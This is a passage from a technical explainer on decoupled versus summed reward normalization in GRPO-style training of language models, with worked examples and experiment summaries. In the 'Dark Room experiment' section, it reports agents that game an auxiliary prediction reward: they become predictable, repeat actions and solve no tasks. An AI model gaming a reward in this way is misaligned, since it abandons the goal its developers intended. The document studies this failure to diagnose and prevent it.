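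The signal remains because the rewards have different spreads. If three rollouts each earn a different one of three rewards, the spreads are equal and the normalized rewards again sum to zero for every rollout. Two pass-or-fail rewards with a constant total always have equal spreads, so their normalized values always sum to zero.

A non-zero signal can still train the model toward wrong answers. If the first reward is for correctness and the others are for format and length, training makes the two right answers less likely and the two wrong ones more likely. The effect is small here, but it comes entirely from how many rollouts earned each reward. With equal weights, the developer's total reward is the same for all four answers.

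### What batch-wise normalization does

Adding more rewards makes the combined advantages larger. The sum of K uncorrelated, normalized rewards has a standard deviation of √K, so going from two active rewards to eight doubles the typical size of an advantage. If the rewards agree with one another, the increase is larger, up to a factor of four. GDPO includes the batch step to keep the advantages in a stable range as the number of rewards grows. In a comparison of training with and without the step, runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

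As Liu and colleagues published it, the step only changes the overall scale. Each normalized reward sums to zero within its group, so the batch mean m is also zero and subtracting it has no effect. Dividing every advantage in the batch by the same positive number cannot separate tied rollouts, reorder the others or change the ratio between any two advantages.

The division must use the spread of the whole batch to preserve the differences between answers that normalizing each reward separately keeps. In the worked example, the combined advantages have a spread of 0.92 in the first group and 2 in the second, where one rollout earned both rewards and the others earned neither. Dividing each group by its own spread would give both groups a spread of 1. With two rollouts, totals of 0 and 2 would again produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1.

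A constant change of scale probably matters less than you would expect from the formula. AdamW, the default optimizer according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient, so a fixed factor such as √K largely cancels out. The batch step has more effect when the size of the advantages changes from one batch to the next. If only a quarter of the groups have nonzero advantages, s is about half of what it would be if all groups did, so the step roughly doubles the advantages in those groups. If only one group in a hundred does, the factor is about ten. This keeps updates from fading as the model masters most prompts, but it also enlarges any noise in the remaining advantages.

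The implementation in verl differs in a way that can change the advantages' signs. It first copies each rollout's combined advantage to all of that rollout's tokens, and then calculates the mean and standard deviation over tokens. Long answers thus count for more than short ones, and the mean is generally no longer zero. Suppose a batch contains two groups of two rollouts, with one reward:

| Rollout | Tokens | Advantage before the batch step | Normalized over rollouts | Normalized over tokens |
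|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, right | 100 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Group 1, wrong | 300 | −0.71 | −1.22 | −1.13 |
| Group 2, either of two equal answers | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

Because the wrong answer is long, the mean advantage over tokens is negative, and subtracting it raises every advantage. Training now reinforces both answers in the second group, even though they received the same rewards. If the longer answers were the better ones, subtracting the mean would lower every advantage instead. A larger batch usually makes this shift smaller, but the shift remains if length and quality are related throughout the data.

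Developers can also use a batch-wide scale without decoupling the rewards. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* describes a setting that scales rewards by their standard deviation over the entire batch instead of within each group. If the rewards are summed first, this is mean-only GRPO with the advantages rescaled across the batch, so rollouts in the same group with equal totals still get the same advantage.

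### Support in training libraries

Liu and colleagues first released GDPO as modified copies of existing libraries. Their published example modifies version 0.18.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. TRL has since added the method, which developers can select by setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to `"normalize_then_sum"`. Hugging Face's formulas for this option include the weights and the batch step. The default remains `"sum_then_normalize"`.

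In verl, the developer selects the advantage estimator `gdpo` and lists the names of the separate rewards. The reward function must return each reward under its own name, and training stops with an error if one is missing. All weights are 1 unless the developer specifies others. The underlying function can also run without separate rewards, using only the single reward it receives. If that reward is already a sum, the function cannot normalize its components separately.

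NVIDIA supports GDPO in its own library, NeMo-RL, and supplies an example configuration for training on mathematics.

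## A rare correct answer beside common format and style rewards

Early in training on hard problems, a group often contains one right answer and several wrong ones that follow the format. How well the model learns from the right answer depends on its advantage relative to theirs. The examples below weight the correctness and format rewards equally and use groups with at least one right answer, because a group without one provides no correctness signal.

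### One right answer among eight

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is correct but unformatted, one is wrong and unformatted, and six are wrong but well formatted. Seven answers have a total reward of 1, and one has 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so normalizing the summed rewards gives the correct answer and the six well-formatted wrong ones the same advantage, 0.125 / 0.354 = 0.354.

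Decoupled normalization uses a mean of 0.125 and a spread of 0.354 for correctness, and a mean of 0.75 and a spread of 0.463 for format.

| Rollout | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | Decoupled normalization | Summed normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 2.475 | −1.620 | 0.855 | 0.354 |
| Format only (six rollouts) | −0.354 | 0.540 | 0.187 | 0.354 |
| Neither | −0.354 | −1.620 | −1.974 | −2.475 |

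The right answer's advantage is now more than four times that of each well-formatted wrong answer. Training still reinforces those six wrong answers, whose advantages add up to 1.12, more than the right answer's. But the wrong answer without formatting has a large negative advantage, which brings the total for all seven wrong answers to −0.855, compared with −0.354 under summed normalization. Training on the whole group therefore favours right answers more strongly than before.

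### Why the right answer comes out ahead

The gap between 0.855 and 0.187 follows from the formula in the previous section, 1/σ_correct − 1/σ_format. The formula holds because a rollout that earns a pass-or-fail reward with mean μ and spread σ always scores 1/σ more than one that misses it:

(1 − μ)/σ − (0 − μ)/σ = 1/σ

In this group, the correct-only rollout gains 2.83 on correctness and loses 2.16 on format, so its lead is 0.67.

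*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) expresses the normalized values of a single pass-or-fail reward in terms of its success rate p. With divisor G, a success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so the difference between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This difference is smallest at a success rate of 50 percent, where it is 2, and grows equally in both directions, reaching 3.33 at 10 and 90 percent. Between a correct-only rollout and a format-only one, the larger advantage therefore goes to the rollout that passes the reward whose success rate is further from 50 percent.

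In groups of eight, the values are:

| Rollouts that earn the reward | Spread | Gain from earning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.354 | 2.83 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.463 | 2.16 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.518 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 1.87 |

Rarity alone makes no difference, since a reward that seven of eight rollouts earn counts as much as one that a single rollout earns. Most of the variation in the table is between the top two rows. If one of the six well-formatted answers in the example were also correct, two rollouts would earn the correctness reward and six would earn the format reward. The two rewards would then have equal spreads, and the correct-only answer would again tie with the format-only ones.

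### A right answer penalized for its format

The same rule can work against correctness. Suppose that in a group of 16, four answers are right and 15 are well formatted, and the only unformatted answer is one of the right ones. Correctness has a success rate of 25 percent and a spread of 0.447, while format has a success rate of 94 percent and a spread of only 0.25, so format outweighs correctness.

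| Rollout | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | Decoupled normalization | Summed normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 1.68 | −3.75 | −2.07 | −0.47 |
| Both (three rollouts) | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
| Format only (12 rollouts) | −0.56 | 0.25 | −0.31 | −0.47 |

Summed normalization treats the unformatted right answer like the 12 wrong ones. Decoupled normalization pushes the model away from the right answer almost seven times as strongly as from each wrong one, with advantages of −2.07 and −0.31. The difference between these advantages matches the lead formula, 2.24 − 4 = −1.76.

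The lowest value that normalization can produce in a group of 16 is −3.75. Wang (2026) points out in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that a normalized value in a group of n cannot be further from zero than (n − 1)/√n. A rollout reaches this limit when all the others have the same reward and it has a different one. The limit is 1.5 in a group of four, 2.47 in a group of eight, 3.75 in a group of 16 and almost 7.9 in a group of 64. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare correct answer, but it also raises the maximum penalty for being the only rollout to break the format.

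Decoupled normalization discourages this correct answer more than the wrong ones, only because nearly every other answer passed the format check. A developer who cares more about correctness than format would not want that. The negative advantage is not an error in itself, since every other rollout in the group earned at least one reward, so with equal weights none did worse. Summed normalization also makes the answer less likely. The model can still learn from the three answers that are both correct and well formatted, which get the largest advantages.

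Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same problem in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, using four rollouts with graded rewards. Summed normalization gives two of the rollouts the same advantage. GDPO gives a higher advantage to the one with the lower correctness score, because its format score is higher and nearly all the format scores are close to the maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that a reward's weight should depend on how much room for improvement remains.

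### How the balance changes during training

Models often learn format and length sooner than correctness. In one of Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, for example, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 steps. So which reward has the success rate further from 50 percent can change during training.

The table is based on groups of eight rollouts, with correctness and format assumed to be independent. The earlier example had success rates of 5 percent for correctness and 60 percent for format. Later in training, the rates might be 30 and 95 percent. The table includes only groups with at least one rollout that is correct but fails the format check and at least one that passes the format check but is incorrect. These make up 15 percent of all groups at the earlier stage and 11 percent at the later one. In every one of them, summing the rewards before normalization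 gives both kinds of rollout the same advantage.

| Success rates | Decoupling favours the right answer | Tie remains | Decoupling favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 5%, format 60% | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Correctness 30%, format 95% | 4% | 14% | 82% |

Decoupling helps a rare right answer in nearly all the groups where it could at the earlier stage, but usually hurts it at the later stage. These calculations assume fixed success rates that are the same for every prompt. In practice, prompts differ in difficulty, so a single batch can contain groups typical of each stage.

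*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues for separate normalization for nearly the opposite reason. Its models learn to classify images from rewards for format and accuracy. According to the paper, the format reward may reach its maximum early, dominate the total and dilute the accuracy reward, and normalizing each reward separately prevents this.

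Subtracting the group mean removes a format reward that every rollout earns, even though it makes up a large part of the total. If nearly every rollout earns it, the reward has a small spread and therefore little effect on how the rollouts' sums differ. Normalizing each reward separately increases that effect. The paper's argument fits the period before the model masters the format, when the success rate is moderate and the spread is large.

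### MO-GRPO's two theorems

Comparing two rollouts shows which one training prefers, but not how much each reward influences the whole group. Ichihara and colleagues measure this influence by the correlation between a reward and the advantage, where 1 means the advantage rises in exact proportion to the reward and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The values given earlier for uncorrelated rewards are special cases of their two theorems.

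Their theorem for summed normalization says that reward k has a correlation with the advantage of

(σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σσₖ)

Here σₖ is the spread of reward k, σ is the spread of the total, and Xₖ is the sum of reward k's covariances with the other rewards. The advantage is the total reward after a shift and a rescaling, which do not affect correlations, so reward k has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total. The covariance of reward k with the total is its covariance with itself, σₖ², plus its covariances with the other rewards, Xₖ. Dividing by σₖ and σ gives the correlation.

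If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xₖ is zero and the formula reduces to σₖ/σ. Ichihara and colleagues show in an appendix that the same formula holds for mean-only GRPO, so leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not make the influence of the rewards more equal.

Their theorem for decoupled normalization gives a correlation of

(1 + Zₖ) / √(K + Y)

K is the number of rewards, Zₖ is the sum of reward k's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of Zₖ over all rewards. The proof follows the same steps, but every reward now has a spread of 1, so the spreads drop out and only the correlations remain. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Zₖ and Y are zero, which leaves 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards.

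Ichihara and colleagues state both theorems for infinitely large groups. For a finite group, they replace the theoretical spreads and covariances with those measured in the group, so the result varies from group to group. The two worked groups give the following correlations with the advantage:

| Group | Correctness, summed | Format, summed | Each reward, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight answers right | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
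| Four of 16 answers right | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

With two rewards, decoupling always makes the correlations equal. In the group of eight, where correctness had little influence, this triples its influence. In the group of 16, correctness already had most of the influence, and decoupling shifts some of it to format. After decoupling, all the correlations are below 0.71 because the two rewards are negatively correlated in both groups.

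The success rates from the previous table show the same reversal. In very large groups with independent rewards, summed normalization gives correlations of 0.41 for correctness and 0.91 for format at the earlier stage, and 0.90 for correctness and 0.43 for format at the later stage. Decoupled normalization gives 0.71 for both rewards at both stages.

Because the rewards have equal influence, each additional one reduces the share of the variation in the advantages that correctness accounts for. If K rewards are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the advantage add up to 1, so each accounts for 1/K of the variation. Correctness therefore accounts for half with one auxiliary reward and a fifth with four. Only rewards that vary within the group count towards K.

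Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, blames this kind of dilution for a failed attempt to train a search agent. The five rewards covered the agent's answer quality, use of evidence, efficiency, and habits. Verma tried four versions of separate normalization, and none did better than a single combined reward. This evidence is limited because one version crashed, another ran out of memory, and the versions differed in other ways.

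Verma also argues that the rewards' signals partly cancelled because the rewards were correlated. But normalized rewards cancel only when they conflict. That may have happened here with answer quality and low cost, since Verma reports that successful searches tended to cost more.

The theorems don't show that equal influence is desirable. Ichihara and colleagues write that equal weighting is reasonable when the goals matter equally and the main problem is a difference in scale. They warn that it can cause trouble when one goal has priority, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. Both concerns can apply when a correctness check is combined with a style reward model.

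### Small differences in style scores

In an earlier group of four with graded style scores, a wrong answer that led on style by only 0.01 tied with the right answer. In a larger group, the wrong answer can rank above the right one.

In this group of eight, one answer is right but has the lowest style score, and one wrong answer has the highest.

| Rollout | Correctness | Style | Summed normalization | Decoupled normalization |
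|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.80 | 2.47 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answer, best style | 0 | 0.82 | −0.33 | 1.52 |
| Other wrong answers (six) | 0 | 0.81 | −0.36 | −0.35 |

Style scores have little effect on the advantages when the rewards are summed before normalization. Normalizing each reward separately gives the most stylish wrong answer an advantage 2.5 times that of the right answer, although their style scores differ by only 0.02.

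When each reward is divided by its own standard deviation within the group, being right adds 1/σ_correct to an answer's advantage, and a style lead of d adds d/σ_style. A wrong answer therefore gets a higher advantage than a right one when its style lead is greater than σ_style/σ_correct, which in this group is 0.0053/0.354, or about 0.015. If the rewards were summed before normalization, the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible if style scores run from 0 to 1.

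The threshold shrinks along with the spread of the style scores. If the scores in the table were ten times closer together, the decoupled advantages would stay almost the same, and a style lead of 0.002 would outweigh correctness. GDPO's stabilizing constant has a noticeable effect only when the spread is not much larger than the constant.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive how much a small change in one rollout's reward changes its decoupled advantage, taking into account that the change also moves the group's mean and spread. With divisor G, the rate is

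(wₖ/σₖ) × (1 − 1/G − zᵢₖ²/G)

where wₖ is the reward's weight and zᵢₖ is the rollout's normalized reward. The factor wₖ/σₖ is the effective weight from the previous section. The factor in brackets is largest for a rollout near the group mean and approaches zero for one near the limit of (n − 1)/√n. Small style differences therefore have the most effect among otherwise average answers.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as the sum of an answer's true quality and random noise. Dividing scores by their spread enlarges small differences and gives each prompt the same overall weight, even if most of the variation in its scores is noise. The paper concludes that the division helps when scores are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together.

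The paper's experiments partly support this. With scores from a reward model, leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. With right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems, leaving it out made little difference. Neither experiment normalized several rewards separately, so they test the enlargement but not how an enlarged reward affects a correctness reward used with it.

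*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the harm. Dividing by the spread puts a lower bound on the error in the estimated update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. If the spread is ten times smaller and nothing else changes, the minimum error is a hundred times larger. The result is for a single reward, but decoupled normalization applies the same division to each reward.

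When a group contains both right and wrong answers, summing the rewards before normalizing protects against this noise. The differences in correctness keep the spread of the total large, so dividing by it leaves a small style difference small. In the last example, a style difference of 0.01 becomes 0.03 under summed normalization and 1.87 under decoupled normalization.

A reward can have a small spread without being noisy. In the first worked group, correctness had the smaller spread because only one answer was right, which is why decoupling helped. Jiang and colleagues instead treat low variance as a sign of noise. Their method, DVAO, normalizes each reward separately, then weights it in proportion to its spread. This weighting cancels the earlier division by the spread, so the result is the total reward's distance from its mean, divided by one number for the whole group.

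In the style example, DVAO gives the right answer an advantage of 2.41 and the most stylish wrong answer −0.32. In the first worked group, it gives the right answer and the six well-formatted wrong ones 0.15 each, so they tie again after decoupling had given them different advantages.

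## Groups in which every answer is wrong

On hard problems, many groups contain no right answer. Every rollout in such a group has a correctness reward of 0, so only the auxiliary rewards affect the advantages used in training.

### What remains when correctness is constant

When every answer in a group is wrong, summed and decoupled normalization give the same advantages if there is one auxiliary reward and the weights are equal. The total for each answer is then just its auxiliary reward, so summed normalization normalizes that reward alone. Decoupled normalization does the same and adds zero for correctness. Both methods divide by the standard deviation, which rescales differences of any size to the same scale, while mean-only GRPO leaves their size unchanged.

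The table shows two groups of eight wrong answers. The first has a format reward, and the second has the style scores from the previous section.

| Wrong answer | Auxiliary reward | Summed or decoupled normalization | Mean-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: format passed (six rollouts) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Group 1: format failed (two rollouts) | 0 | −1.62 | −0.75 |
| Group 2: best style | 0.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
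| Group 2: average style (six rollouts) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2: worst style | 0.80 | −1.87 | −0.01 |

Summed normalization keeps these style differences small when the group contains a right answer, but enlarges them as much as decoupled normalization does when every answer is wrong.

The two methods also differ when the auxiliary reward has a small weight. In summed normalization, a format weight of 0.1 scales both the distances from the mean and the spread, so it cancels when one is divided by the other, and the advantages in the first group stay at 0.54 and −1.62. GDPO applies the weight after dividing, which gives 0.054 and −0.162.

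Even when every answer in a group is wrong, a signal from format alone can help a model that rarely writes readable tool calls, because the model has to learn the format before its calls can work. The signal does harm if it leads the model away from solving the task or is mostly noise.

### How often correctness is active

A pass-or-fail reward is active unless all G rollouts pass or all of them fail. If each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the group is active is

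1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each answer has a 2 percent chance of being correct, the correctness reward varies within about 15 percent of groups of eight and 28 percent of groups of 16. In nearly all the other groups, every answer is wrong. A format reward that 60 percent of answers earn varies within 98 percent of groups of eight. If the two rewards are independent, format is the only reward that varies in about 84 percent of groups of eight.

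Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (October 2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, call the share of groups in which a reward is active its active-group density. They prove that calculating this density from the average success rate overestimates it when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the 2 percent average arises because the model succeeds 20 percent of the time on one prompt in ten and always fails the rest. The correctness reward is then active in only 8 percent of groups of eight. Groups of 16 raise this to just under 10 percent, which is the limit for any group size.

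### DARA's correction for rarely active rewards

Decoupled normalization gives rewards equal scale within a group where they are all active, but a reward that is active more often contributes more over the whole batch. Zheng and colleagues measure this contribution by a reward's "advantage energy", the sum of its squared normalized values over all rollouts in the batch.

Every active group contributes exactly G − 1 to this sum. By the definition of the sample standard deviation, the squared distances from the group mean add up to (G − 1)σ². Normalization divides each distance by σ, which divides this total by σ² and leaves G − 1. An inactive group contributes zero. For B groups and a density of π, the energy is therefore Bπ(G − 1). In 100 groups of eight, a correctness reward with a 2 percent success rate has an expected energy of about 104, compared with 688 for the format reward.

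Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA) is a modification of GDPO that evens out these totals. It multiplies each normalized reward by

√(highest density / own density)

The formula takes a square root because multiplying a reward by w multiplies its energy by w². In the example, correctness gets a weight of √(0.98 / 0.149), or about 2.6, and format keeps a weight of 1. In groups of 16, the weight for correctness would be about 1.9. DARA recalculates the weights for every batch and caps them at 5 in the mathematics experiments. In groups of eight, with the same format reward, the weight for correctness reaches this cap when the success rate falls to about 0.5 percent.

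An all-wrong group still provides no correctness signal under DARA, because multiplying zero by the weight of 2.6 gives zero. The weight gives groups with a right answer more influence relative to all-wrong groups, but it does not make their signal more reliable, because it multiplies the useful part of the update and the random error by the same factor.

One version, DARA-Sym, applies the weight to both positive and negative values. The other, DARA-Asym, applies it only to positive values so that, for example, a right answer that is too long does not receive a larger length penalty. As a side effect of DARA-Asym's weighting, the values in a group no longer sum to zero, so the batch mean is positive, and subtracting it gives a slightly negative advantage to every rollout in a group without any signal.

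Zheng and colleagues tested DARA on tool calling and mathematics. In tool calling, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14 to 15 training steps with DARA and 19 with GDPO. Final accuracy was within a point of GDPO's. The mathematics experiments rewarded right answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On a 4-billion-parameter model, both versions of DARA and GDPO all reached 80 percent compliance with the length limit at step 20. They separated only at stricter levels:

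| Steps to reach 99 percent length compliance | GDPO | DARA-Asym | DARA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 111 | 66 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 142 | 56 | 50 |

In these experiments, the rarely active rewards were format and length, not correctness. Correctness stayed active in tool calling because partial credit often separates calls even when all of them are wrong. The length reward became rarely active because nearly every answer already satisfied it. At step 40 of the mathematics training, length had only 31 to 46 percent of the energy of correctness before weighting. DARA therefore strengthened an auxiliary reward relative to correctness. DARA-Sym, which strengthened it most, was 1.4 to 2.4 points less accurate than DARA-Asym on all three mathematics models.

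A further experiment compared DARA with a fixed weight of 5 for length and 1 for correctness, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DARA-Asym | 48.0% | 4.2% |
| Fixed weight, positive values only | 46.8% | 3.1% |
| DARA-Sym | 46.7% | 0.9% |
| Fixed weight, all values | 46.0% | 0.9% |

The fixed weight lowered accuracy by about a point and shortened answers slightly or not at all. But it was set to 5, the cap that DARA's length weight reached only around steps 48 to 62. The comparison therefore favours raising the weight gradually over starting at the maximum, but does not show whether a moderate fixed weight would do as well. The runs shared one random seed, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

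Density does not distinguish a reward the model nearly always misses from one it nearly always earns. In groups of eight, a 98 percent success rate gives the same density as 2 percent. DARA should help a rare correctness reward early in training, but the experiments did not test that case. Later in training, it can favor the format reward over correctness. If correctness has risen to 30 percent and format to 95 percent, DARA gives format a weight of 1.7 and correctness a weight of 1.

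### The Dark Room experiment

Wang studied what happens when no attempt in a group succeeds and an enlarged auxiliary reward dominates. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that allows up to 50 actions per attempt. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. Before seeing each action's result, the agent also had to predict features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program checked the prediction, and the auxiliary reward was the change in accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by 0.1.

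The prediction reward can change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, because the changes in accuracy add up to the last accuracy minus the first. But GRPO normalizes rewards within a group, and here each group pooled the individual steps of four attempts at the same task, up to 200 values. If all four attempts fail, only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions vary within the group.

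The paper's proposition covers this case. Let λ be the prediction reward's coefficient, sᵢ the accumulated change in accuracy for attempt i, and pᵢ its penalties. The total reward is then C + λsᵢ − pᵢ, where C is the same for every failed attempt. If the penalties hardly vary, normalization gives

(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and spread of s. The coefficient cancels, just as a small format weight did under summed normalization. If the penalties vary much more than the predictions, the advantages follow the penalties and λ again has no effect. It matters only when the two vary by similar amounts.

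Wang checked this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and training collapsed each time. Without division by the spread, the largest advantages were about 0.1. The collapsed agents predicted every observation correctly but solved no tasks. In a replay, one of these agents visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time.

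The collapse reinforces itself. Predictable behaviour leads to fewer successes, so more groups contain only failed answers, and in those groups training mainly rewards prediction. The share of all-failed groups eventually reached 100 percent in the two runs where this was measured.

The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on 140 validation games.

| Training setup | Success rate |
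|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
| GRPO with prediction reward (two runs) | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Mean-only GRPO with prediction reward | 52.9% |
| Mean-only GRPO, no prediction reward | 57.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Decoupled normalization, prediction limited to a small weight (two runs) | 27.9%, 32.1% |

Removing the division by the spread prevented the collapse. It did not make the prediction reward useful, since mean-only GRPO did at least as well without that reward. The change also had to come before the collapse. When Wang switched a collapsed model to mean-only GRPO, the model solved no tasks over the next 50 steps, so training had no successes to reinforce.

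Decoupled normalization with a small weight avoided the collapse, but success was still lower than without the prediction reward. Wang points to how the prediction advantages change. Under mean-only GRPO, they shrink as the agents' predictions become more alike, whereas decoupled normalization keeps scaling the remaining differences up to the same size. The size of the advantages does not explain the lower success, because they were slightly larger under mean-only GRPO.

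Most setups ran only once and used one family of models, so gaps of 10 or 15 points between them may be due to chance. The difference between total collapse and success in half the games is much too large to be explained that way. The pattern also appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded task scores, where success during training was 60 percent without the prediction reward, 1 percent with it, and 59 percent with it under mean-only GRPO. The problem can arise even when not every answer in a group is wrong, as long as the task reward varies little compared with the auxiliary one.

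When every answer in a group is wrong, a format check is less dangerous than a prediction or style score. The check stops providing a training signal once every rollout passes, while graded scores can keep varying throughout training.

### When the auxiliary reward is noisy

The agents in the Dark Room experiment could raise their reward by becoming predictable. To separate this from the effect of noise, Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied as much from step to step. The results showed that an enlarged random reward is harmful even when the model cannot exploit it. Success fell to 23 percent near the end of training, compared with 50 percent for the corresponding run without the extra reward, though it did not collapse completely.

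Reward models also produce noise. If eight wrong answers are equally good in style, any differences in their style scores are error, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that error into a training signal as large as one from real differences.

The experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* fit this. With reward-model scores, omitting the division by the standard deviation also raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. Omitting it made little difference in the mathematics experiments, but this doesn't show that dividing would be safe when a style reward is added, because with only a right-or-wrong reward, an all-wrong group has zero advantages with or without the division.

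*RAGEN-2*, a study of how agents' reasoning deteriorates during training, sorted prompts into six equal-sized sets by how much the reward varied between attempts, then measured the size of the gradient, which determines the update. The part of the gradient that came from rewards grew with reward variance, but it remained substantial for prompts with almost no variance, even though these carried almost no useful signal. The part that came from general constraints, such as the penalty for drifting from a reference model, was about the same for every set. Low-variance prompts therefore push the model in directions that have little to do with the task.

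### Larger groups

A larger group is more likely to contain a right answer, but if the number of rollouts per training step is fixed, it leaves room for fewer prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested this trade-off in tool calling with 2,048 rollouts per step. The table applies their four group sizes to a hypothetical correctness reward with a 2 percent success rate on every prompt.

| Group size | Prompts per step | Groups with a right answer | Share of groups all wrong | Correctness energy |
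|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 40 | 92% | 119 |
| 8 | 256 | 38 | 85% | 267 |
| 16 | 128 | 35 | 72% | 530 |
| 32 | 64 | 30 | 52% | 945 |

Every row has about 41 right answers, which is 2 percent of 2,048 rollouts, regardless of group size. In larger groups, more of the wrong answers share a group with a right one, so fewer rollouts train the model on format or style alone. Correctness energy rises with group size because each active group contributes G − 1.

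In the experiment, the format reward was active more often in larger groups and reached 0.8 sooner with every method. GDPO learned format slowly and inconsistently in small groups but reliably in groups of 16 and 32. DARA was faster than GDPO at every size. The rare signal was again format, so the study supports the reasoning about density but does not show that correctness improves.

Larger groups reduce the variety of prompts in each step, from 512 prompts with groups of four to 64 with groups of 32. They also give a single right answer a larger advantage, up to 5.5 in a group of 32 compared with 1.5 in a group of four, which makes the update depend more on individual rollouts. Larger groups do not prevent an exploitable reward from dominating training. In the Dark Room experiment, success fell to zero by step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups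 of 16.

### Dropping all-wrong groups

Training can also skip all-wrong groups, as *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did when training models to reason in fewer tokens. The method cuts answers off at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which makes right answers rare, and more than half the groups were all wrong early in training. With a single right-or-wrong reward, these groups have zero advantages, so skipping them discards no reward signal.

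Discarding groups in which every answer is wrong also discards their auxiliary rewards. If the model has not yet learned the format, these groups may contain most of the examples it could learn the format from. In the Dark Room experiment, dropping all-failed groups removed between 23 and 77 percent of the samples at each step. This prevented the collapse, but the success rate was 12 points lower than with mean-only GRPO.

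Replacing the dropped groups takes more sampling. At a 2 percent success rate, a trainer that wants 512 groups of eight with a correctness signal has to generate about 3,400 groups, nearly seven times as many. With groups of 16, it has to generate only about 1,850 groups, but the total number of rollouts does not fall.

To remove all-wrong groups, the filter also has to check the correctness reward separately. A rule that discards a group only if all its total rewards are equal keeps an all-wrong group whenever the format or length rewards differ. Zheng and colleagues used such a rule in their mathematics experiments.

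*RAGEN-2* instead ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90 percent. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate on the puzzle game Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 percent. In a separate Sokoban comparison, steps took 26 to 41 percent less time because fewer groups entered the update. With GRPO, however, the filter lowered success in the navigation game FrozenLake by 3 points. When the researchers made the outcomes of moves in that game mostly random, the filter's advantage disappeared, because high variance no longer meant that one attempt was better than another. A noisy style reward could mislead a filter on the summed reward in the same way.

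### A batch-level denominator

Bian and colleagues also replaced the group's spread with the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, which Hugging Face's software offers as a setting.

If the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, a group whose rewards barely differ keeps small advantages. Suppose that 2 percent of answers are right and that style scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the batch. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.17. In an all-wrong group, a style difference of 0.01 then becomes an advantage difference of 0.06, compared with 1.87 when the trainer divides by the group's own standard deviation.

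In the *TRiMS* experiments, the batch-level denominator lowered the largest advantage from 3.75, the limit for a single right answer in a group of 16, to 1.88. When the denominator was the group's own spread, the reward dropped sharply near step 280, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell below 5 percent mid-training, whereas it stayed above 10 percent with the batch-level denominator. Bian and colleagues used only a right-or-wrong reward, so the experiment shows a benefit for stability but does not test an auxiliary reward in all-wrong groups. The Dark Room study comes closer to such a test because it included a run with REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole batch, and training did not collapse despite the prediction reward.

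The batch-level denominator reduces the advantages of rare right answers along with the noise. That was its purpose in *TRiMS*, but a developer may want the model to learn as much as possible from those answers. The denominator also protects against noise only when the batch contains enough right answers. If the batch contains none, the denominator depends only on the auxiliary rewards. When these hardly vary across the batch, dividing by it enlarges their small differences again.

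## Training experiments on summed and decoupled normalization

Researchers have trained models with both methods on tool calling, coding, translation and mathematics. Decoupled normalization usually performed better, but the results for mathematics with a length limit conflict.

### Tool calling

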